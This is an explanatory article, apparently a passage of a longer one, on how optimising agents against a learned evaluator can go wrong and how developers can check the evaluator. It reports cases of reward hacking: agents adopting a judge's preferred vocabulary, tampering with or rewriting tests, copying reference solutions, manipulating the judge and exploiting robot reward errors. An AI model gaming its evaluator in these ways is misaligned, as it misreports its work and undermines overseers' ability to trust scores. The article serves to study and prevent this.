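# Optimising a population of agents against a learned evaluator: how to check that the evaluator learned the right distinction

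## What is trained, what is optimised and how it can go wrong

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of other AI systems. Developers use its scores to improve agents, which are programs in which an AI model carries out a task such as answering a question or moving a robot arm. They produce many agents, or many variants of one agent, score them, and shift the whole group towards the behaviour that scored well. The evaluator replaces a judgement that people could make themselves, but not often enough. If it wrongly gives some behaviour a high score, the same process can shift the agents towards that behaviour.

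The evaluator may be a reward model (a network that outputs a number for how good a piece of behaviour is), a classifier that sorts behaviour into classes, or a language model that judges behaviour according to grading instructions. The intended quality is the property the developer wants the agents to have and the evaluator to detect. The evaluator score is the number the evaluator outputs. The population is the group of agents that the developer scores and selects or trains, and optimisation is any process that moves the population towards higher scores. An exploit is behaviour that lacks the intended quality but scores well because of an evaluator mistake.

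### Two stages

The work starts with labels. People look at examples of behaviour and give verdicts or grades, or they see two answers side by side and pick the better one. The developer then trains the evaluator to reproduce those labels. For comparisons the standard tool, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

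$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the evaluator's scores for the two answers, and training adjusts the evaluator until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and check the evaluator on those. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) held out a tenth of the labelled examples. Such held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its peculiarities.

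During optimisation, the agents act, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps or reinforces the high scorers. This loop repeats without anyone having to read the individual answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses human feedback to learn what to achieve and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. It proposes running both at the same time, with people correcting the evaluator as the agents change. Many developers instead freeze the evaluator before optimisation starts, which is simpler.

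Suppose a company builds agents that answer questions from a document, such as a contract or a laboratory report. The company wants the document to support every claim in an answer. Annotators label answers as supported or unsupported, and the company trains an evaluator on these labels. The labels are all correct, but most of the supported answers in the training data quote the document, because the careful writers who produced them liked to quote, and most of the unsupported answers contain no quotations. An evaluator can fit these labels by checking whether the document supports the claims, but it can fit them nearly as well by looking for quotation marks, which is much easier to learn.

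### Why anyone uses a learned evaluator

Human judgement is slow and expensive, and optimisation needs a great deal of it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a brief. Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent could take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game, which rules out human feedback on every move. Gao and colleagues could not afford human labels for their study of optimisation against a learned evaluator, so they used a large reward model in place of the humans.

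With robots, each trial also takes time, because a physical arm has to carry out the task, such as opening a drawer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour and compared them on availability (how early and often verdicts arrive, and how few resources they need) and credibility (how much anyone can learn about the task from a high score). Credibility fell as availability rose. Human verdicts came closest to the intended task but needed the most resources. Learned evaluators needed few resources to query, but their verdicts were reliable only to the extent that they generalised beyond the training data.

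Engineers who use evolutionary search make the same trade-off when they replace a slow simulation or experiment with a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) notes that an inaccurate surrogate can send the search in the wrong direction, though its errors may sometimes help the search get out of a dead end.

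This approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it, as Leike and colleagues state explicitly. Where that assumption fails, the labels are bad before any training begins.

### Three ways to raise the score

Best-of-n is the simplest optimisation method. An agent produces n candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the highest evaluator score. This needs no further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-n as a random search for a high-scoring output, and adds that a larger n raises the chance of a strong response but may make it easier to find one that exploits the evaluator's errors.

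Evolutionary selection repeats the choice over generations. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model writes a population of candidate solutions and another judges each against a list of specific yes-or-no requirements. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation. The top half become parents, the writing model revises them using the judge's comments, and the offspring fill the remaining places. With only four candidates and three rounds, the share of requirements met on a software benchmark rose to 61.9%, against 39.9% for the strongest competing system, so a learned evaluator can drive useful evolution. Zhao, Yang and colleagues warn, however, that a population could also evolve solutions that merely cater to the judge's biases. On two of their other benchmarks, the reported result is the judge's own score,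 so it cannot show whether the solutions improved or only catered to those biases.

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how much the optimised agent's behaviour differs from the starting agent's.

The three methods can exploit an evaluator's mistakes in different ways. Best-of-n can return only what the starting agent already produces (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*), so it finds a rare exploit only if it draws enough candidates. Parameter training can make an agent regularly do what it almost never did before. Evolution selects among existing candidates, as best-of-n does, but each new generation starts from the winners and inherits whatever made them win. All three methods can exploit the evaluator's flaw without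 representing it, because they favour whatever scores highly.

Optimising against an evaluator does not always find a way to exploit it. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) had a selector model pick the most promising of n candidate actions at each turn of a long task. A judge then found tampering, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, in 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and the rate did not grow under best-of-n. This is reassuring about tampering but less informative about ordinary misjudgement, because an action that only looked like progress to the selector would tend to end in a failed test, and the judge examined no failed attempts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined the scores themselves, in models that steer robots from images and instructions, and found that a larger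 n increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic.

### Three faults

An evaluator can be wrong in at least three ways that matter here, and a test that detects one may miss another.

The evaluator may have learned the intended quality, but imprecisely. In the document example, it then scores some supported answers too low and some unsupported ones too high. Comparing its scores with labelled answers shows errors that no feature of the answers predicts. Under optimisation, the highest scorers are worse than their scores indicate, because a top score is partly luck, but choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. A constant error does no harm, because, as Wahi notes, the ranking is still exactly right if every score is too high by the same amount.

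Random error is not always so mild. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long tail, hard optimisation can become useless for the true goal or even damage it. The selected candidates are then mostly those with rare, very large errors.

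Another fault is that the evaluator learned a feature that correlated with the intended quality in the training data, rather than the quality itself. In this example, it learned to reward quotation marks instead of support. Held-out examples will not reveal this, because quotations and support occur together in them too. The fault shows up in the scores for supported answers that paraphrase or unsupported answers that contain an irrelevant quotation. During optimisation, the number of quotations rises while the share of supported answers stays the same.

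*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a very similar case in a production system. One language model rewrote the prompts of an agent that reviewed documents, and another judged the agent's explanations. A rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. Wang and colleagues list length, flattery and tidy formatting among the usual features of this kind, and argue that optimisation favours them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

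The remaining fault is harder to catch because it appears only in behaviour that optimised agents produce. Suppose the company has fixed the quotation problem, and the evaluator now scores ordinary answers correctly with or without quotations. Optimisation then produces agents that join genuine fragments from distant pages into a claim that isn't in the document. The evaluator scores these answers incorrectly. Annotators never saw answers like these because ordinary agents didn't write them.

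Dandapanthula and colleagues use a stylised model to show why ordinary samples miss this. The starting model nearly always gives a good output and very occasionally a bad one, which the judge overrates. Because bad outputs are so rare, the judge's average error on typical outputs is tiny, but with enough optimisation the trained model produces almost only bad outputs. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) make the more general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward model can have low error on its own data and still yield an agent with large regret, the shortfall from the best agent obtainable. This happens mainly because optimisation changes which behaviour the evaluator has to score.

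If the evaluator has learned the wrong distinction, the fault shows in the answers of agents already changed by optimisation, or in inputs that someone has deliberately searched for. During a run, the sign of this fault is overoptimisation, when the evaluator score keeps rising while the intended quality falls. Leike and colleagues reproduce an early example in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it on Atari games, and the evaluator score climbed while the real game score collapsed.

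The problem can occur without a fall in the success rate, though. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tuned a robot's control policy against a learned visual evaluator, and the robot opened the correct drawer more often but also opened the wrong one more often.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

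Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four kinds:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention raises the measure by a route that does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals makes the relation collapse.

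Random error is regressional, and every inexact measure has some. The spliced fragments are extremal. Quotation marks are a causal problem when someone rewrites a prompt to add more of them, but picking among finished answers would not count, because Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "causal" for interventions. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, and their treatment of answer length suggests how much the kinds overlap. Length is a causal problem if informative answers happen to be long and the evaluator learned to score the length. It is an extremal problem if longer answers really were better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond that range. In the extremal case, an evaluator can pass a look-alike test on answers of ordinary length and still be exploitable with very long ones.

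Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies. Wang and colleagues now list manipulating the judge and rewriting the tests among the known patterns. Neither behaviour proves that an agent has goals of its own, since selection for high scores alone can produce it.

### The order of the checks

The developer can do most of the checks before optimisation, when correcting a mistake requires some relabelling rather than a whole new run. The developer first tests the evaluator on cases that separate the intended quality from features easily mistaken for it. These include hard negatives, which have those features but lack the quality. The developer then tests the evaluator on fresh answers from the agents, since it will have to score answers like these. After that, the developer finds out which features affect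 the score and searches for inputs that score high but deserve to score low.

Agents may first produce unfamiliar behaviour during the run, so the developer keeps checking the evaluator throughout. The developer tracks its scores alongside a separate measure of the intended quality that is not used in optimisation, such as human labels on a small sample. With a population, the developer also checks whether agents inherit or copy exploits from one another, and whether the final winner is better or only luckier. If a check fails, the developer repairs the evaluator or limits the optimisation. After a repair, the developer repeats the full sequence of checks, because the agents will now optimise against the repaired evaluator.

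## How selection enlarges an evaluator's errors

Selection favours candidates that the evaluator overrates, so a top score is partly luck even if the evaluator's errors average out to zero over all candidates. The size of this effect depends on the number of candidates and the distribution of the errors. Some errors only waste part of the optimisation, while others make the selected candidates worse the longer it continues.

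### Normal errors

In the simplest model, a candidate's score $s$ is its quality $q$ plus an error $e$. The two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. At a given score $s$, a quality of $q$ requires an error of $s-q$, so the probability density of $q$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{q^2}{2\sigma_q^2}-\frac{(s-q)^2}{2\sigma_e^2}\right)$$

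This is again a bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $q/\sigma_q^2=(s-q)/\sigma_e^2$, and solving for $q$ gives the expected quality at that score:

$$E[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s$$

Quality and error each contribute to the score in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues prove this relationship and show that, when quality is normally distributed, it also holds approximately for errors with any distribution, as long as they stay within a narrow range.

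When quality and error each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. On average, half of any score is quality. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58, split equally into 2.29 of quality and 2.29 of error. Selecting with a perfect evaluator would give an expected quality of 3.24.

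| Candidates | Expected top score | Quality in it | Error in it | Quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less to the winner's expected quality than the one before, because the largest of $n$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. But expected quality never falls, so independent normal error can't cause overoptimisation, although it does make the winner's quality lower than its score on average.

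In this model, halving the standard deviation of the evaluator's error, from 1 to 0.5, cuts the quality lost at 1,000 candidates from 0.95 to 0.34. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which studies how far an evaluator's agreement with reality limits the regret of decisions based on it, reports a similar pattern, with each halving of normal noise dividing the regret by 3.2 on average. Regret falls faster than the noise because small errors change the choice only when two candidates are nearly tied, and then the wrong choice is almost as good. However, the correlation between scores and true outcomes could rule out only regret greater than 31 times the actual regret at the highest noise level, and 180 times at the lowest. A developer who knows only the correlation therefore can't tell whether the errors are harmless noise or something much worse.

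### A rare exploit

Suppose instead that the evaluator is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000, and that the remaining one carries an exploit that outscores everything else. The winner is an exploit whenever at least one turns up among the $n$ candidates, which has probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000.

A test on 500 randomly drawn items has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of missing the exploit. The developer would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single occurrence is also easy to overlook, because one wrong verdict in 500 lowers measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

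The evaluator scores far more candidates during optimisation than during testing. A developer who runs best-of-100 on 1,000 questions scores 100,000 candidates. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, whatever the question, and exploits always outscore ordinary candidates, about 95 of the 1,000 final answers would be exploits. An exploit with a smaller advantage wins less often, because it has to beat the best ordinary candidate. In an evolutionary run, a single win may be enough for an exploit to spread, because the winner's offspring can inherit it.

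### Heavy-tailed errors

A real evaluator is rarely perfect except for one unbeatable exploit. If its errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, they include rare errors of every size, some of them enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The normal distribution has a light tail.

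For example, let quality be standard normal as before, but let every error be at least 1, with a probability of $1/x^2$ that it exceeds $x$. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error has a median of about 38, while the best quality is around 3.2. The winner is then nearly always the candidate with the largest error, or one close to it, and its quality is hardly better than that of a candidate picked at random. With these heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is due almost entirely to error, whereas with normal errors it usually reflects high quality too. Kwa and colleagues prove a general result: if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises.

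In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty should keep agents away from such extremes. For an optimised agent $\pi$ and a starting agent $\pi_0$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over all possible outputs. Its unit is the nat. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy tails an agent can push its average score as high as it likes at almost no cost in KL. The construction takes all outputs that score above a high threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of them scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is roughly

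$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\text{original probability of exceeding } t}$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to the threshold $t$, so the ratio of the logarithm to $t$ stays near $c$ however high $t$ is. The logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ when the tail is heavy, so the ratio shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises.

In the example where an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million answers. An agent that produces such answers once in 1,000 raises its average score by about 20, at a KL of about 0.01 nats. If scores were normally distributed, the same KL could raise the average by at most 0.14 standard deviations. The agent's answers may be no better, and a KL monitor would show almost no change in the agent.

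Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Tests of two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, suggest that their scores have light tails. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, but harder to classify on random strings of tokens. An adversarial search also found no string worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1% of the time would take over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results make heavy-tailed errors unlikely in the two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score can in principle hide heavy-tailed errors.

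### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

If errors are light-tailed and independent, quality should keep rising, but it didn't in the experiment that most later work builds on. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to define true quality. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained evaluators with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on such comparisons, then optimised a language model against each evaluator by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could track true quality throughout.

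The gold score first rose with the evaluator score, then fell while the evaluator score kept rising. One question in the data was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small evaluator picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher but whose gold score was −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question jumps around like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

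Gao and colleagues describe the averages with two formulas. They measure distance from the starting agent as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and write $R$ for the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how soon the decline begins, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting agent, because its slope there is infinite.

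*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) follows a definition under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised agent does worse than the starting agent. Overoptimisation begins earlier, when the agent's performance peaks, so a developer who waits for reward hacking in this sense will have lost the whole gain.

The KL of best-of-n follows from $n$ alone if no two candidates share a score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting agent's outputs that score below a given output. The chance that this output wins is then $n u^{n-1}$ times its original probability, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

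$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$. If the gold score peaked at $n=20$, where the KL is about 2 nats, the gain would fall to zero at a KL of about 8 nats by the best-of-n formula, which corresponds to nearly 10,000 candidates.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If an agent has two equally likely outputs, the true KL cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the $n$ candidates are unlikely to contain duplicates. Long written answers usually meet this condition, but when an agent chooses among a handful of actions, the formula overstates how strong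 the optimisation was.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. Such advance predictions are rare for fitted formulas in this field.

Larger evaluators withstood optimisation better. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the decline came later and the peak was higher. More data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. The size of the agent mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both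 peaked at almost the same KL.

At a given KL, the KL penalty raised the evaluator score but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

The gold model is the main weakness of the experiment. It is another reward model with the same architecture as the evaluators, and the experiment defines its judgements as true. The curves therefore leave out any exploit that would also have fooled the human annotators.

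### Why quality falls

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta$ term to the evaluator's failures on answers unlike its training data. Kwa and colleagues use the theory to reach a compatible explanation. The gold score would have kept rising if the errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality, so they suspect that the features that earn an undeserved score also make the answer worse. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

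Dependence of a simple kind is enough to turn the curve down, even when all scores are normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider tasks such as mathematics, where every answer is either correct or wrong. Let correct answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n succeeds if the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the higher average decides, and accuracy improves. With many, the wider spread decides, and accuracy declines towards zero. The two maxima meet at about $n^\star$ candidates, where

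$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

The turning point is very sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores. If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c$ is 1, $n^\star$ is about 3,000 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.25 but only about 260 when $\sigma_w$ is 1.3. A developer would have to measure this spread very precisely to predict a safe $n$, and the formula is only a first approximation.

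Yano and colleagues then used several high-ranking reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, which makes a wrong answer more likely to score highest when there are many candidates. Their analysis also shows that the usual accuracy test, which compares pairs of answers, covers little of this risk. The test measures how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one, and going from one candidate to two helps whenever this happens more than half the time. With thousands of candidates, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring wrong answers, which the test rarely samples.

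### How much optimisation the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of training data. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, the evaluator learns from $M$ comparisons, and the optimised agent may move at most $K$ nats from the starting agent. Quality can then rise by at most

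$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to the question at hand. The limit from $K$ holds for any evaluator, even a perfect one. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of those can be only so good. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the relevant data, further optimisation has no information left to use and only raises the risk of exploiting errors.

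Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached by best-of-n rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. The same pattern appeared with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. For the smallest evaluator, $\ln M$ fitted about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the square root. They did not train agents by reinforcement learning or use human labels, and doing either could change the numbers.

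### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

More labels reduce an evaluator's average error, but the evaluator can still make a large error where it matters. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that if the data distribution is fixed and gives every behaviour some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. How low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour in the data, because the rarer a behaviour is, the less a complete misjudgement of it adds to the average. They also proved that for any fixed average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which an evaluator with that error can lead to an agent with large regret. Penalties for moving away from the starting agent do not remove the problem, they found.

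Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a comparable result that is easy to put numbers on. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the evaluator's mean squared error on the starting agent's answers. Let $C$ measure how much more often some better agent gives its answers than the starting agent does. If the better agent always gives one answer that the starting agent gives once in 1,000 attempts, $C$ is 1,000. For any method of choosing answers with the evaluator's help, there is a case in which the regret is at least

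$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. If an answer occurs once in 1,000 times, its squared error has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the mean. The evaluator can be wrong about that answer by $\sqrt{1000}$ times 0.01, or 0.32, if it is right about everything else. The bound then gives a regret of at least 0.08, eight times the root-mean-square error. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once $n$ passes a critical size.

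More labels don't always fix this. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for any method of learning from a fixed dataset. Part of the unavoidable regret shrinks as the dataset grows, but another part remains because the evaluator can't represent the true quality exactly.

These worst-case theorems show that a bad result is possible despite a good average on ordinary data, but they do not show that bad results are common. A high correlation between score and quality cannot rule out a bad result either. In their framework, Liu and colleagues assume a certain correlation on the starting agent's behaviour, but this does not limit the score of behaviour that the starting agent never shows.

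### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Some errors do no damage, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplified setting, training raises the raw preference for an output at a rate equal to

$$\text{probability of the output}\times(\text{its score}-\text{current average score})$$

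An output that scores below the average becomes less common, so it usually doesn't matter whether the evaluator scored it slightly too low or far too low. Shang and colleagues call such errors benign, unless the output is actually the best one available.

They also prove that an error on a very improbable output has a negligible effect, because the probability multiplies the rate. The theorem covers only a limited training time, and the maximum probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers can easily be too common for the guarantee. The result also doesn't apply to best-of-n, which can pick an exploit the first time it appears.

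Some evaluator errors are beneficial because they keep training from getting stuck on mediocre outputs. Suppose the best output has a true score of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others score −1. The average score is about −0.82. By the formula above, the preference for the mediocre output initially grows about 89 times as fast as the preference for the best one. The agent soon gives the mediocre output almost every time, and training then nearly stops because the average score has risen to almost 0.8. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the agent moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

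The same mechanism makes some small errors harmful. If the agent already gives a bad output often and the evaluator scores it as mediocre, that output can slow training even if it never outscores the best output. The more familiar harmful error gives a bad output the highest score, and training then moves towards it.

Something similar happened when a small language model was trained to follow two formatting rules at once. If the model already satisfied one rule much more often than the other, giving half credit for satisfying a single rule could lead it to learn only the easier one. Giving credit only when it satisfied both could teach it both. When the two rules were about equally hard at the start, both ways of scoring tended to work.

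Despite these differences, standard tests of evaluators count every wrong ranking of two answers equally. Shang and colleagues tried a modified accuracy, which doesn't count wrong rankings as errors if the rejected answers score below the agent's current average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted the improvement in quality. The modified version usually predicted it better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

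## Building test cases that separate the intended quality from its look-alikes

Ordinary held-out answers can't distinguish an evaluator that looks for quotation marks from one that checks the claims. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, then determine which of these models the developer gets.

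One example is a set of 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can substitute for another, so each model used a different selection. All 1,000 did about equally well on new people from the mostly British group that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the model with the best held-out score would have been little better than picking at random for people from other backgrounds.

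The model with the highest held-out accuracy can even be the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so a model needed them to reach the best accuracy. In use, the model would see lesions that nobody had marked yet. The same could happen in the document example if annotators check answers that contain quotations less carefully and sometimes pass a false claim. Quotation marks would then help even an evaluator that checks support perfectly to predict the labels.

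### Accurate evaluators that learned the wrong cause

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the damage in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained an expert agent on the true reward, then made it act at random some of the time to produce attempts of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs, so the labels contained no mistakes. They then trained a small neural network to predict these labels, and trained new agents against the network for a million steps.

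| Task | Evaluator's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of agents trained on the evaluator | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the evaluator scored the failed agents higher than it scored the successful agents trained on the true reward, so lack of training did not cause the failures.

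In the feeding task, the evaluator learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Nearly all the attempts in the data approached the mouth from the front, where the two distances agree. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

The reaching agent folded its arm and spun. Speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data, and the evaluator had given speed a small positive weight. The agent could spin far faster than any arm in that data, so even a small weight produced a very high score. A test at ordinary speeds would have shown only a minor bias.

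The evaluator's inputs also matter. More data and a larger network did not fix the scratching task, but adding an input that recorded whether a successful scratch had just happened greatly improved performance. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that showed whether food was still on the spoon, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward. In the document example, an evaluator that receives the answer but not the document can learn only from look-alikes.

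The way people label pairs can also lead to worse agents without lowering the evaluator's test accuracy. When simulated labellers skipped every pair in which both attempts were poor, the resulting evaluator was at least as accurate on held-out pairs but led to far worse agents. In another comparison, an evaluator with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse agent than one with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem in either case. These results come from small networks in simple simulations, so the size of the losses may not carry over to language models.

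### A good predictor that lowers quality

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example. An agent chooses among three answers, giving A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The chance that people would find an answer acceptable is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The evaluator's score is 0.6 times this chance plus 0.4 times a look-alike feature, which is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1 for C. The scores are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C.

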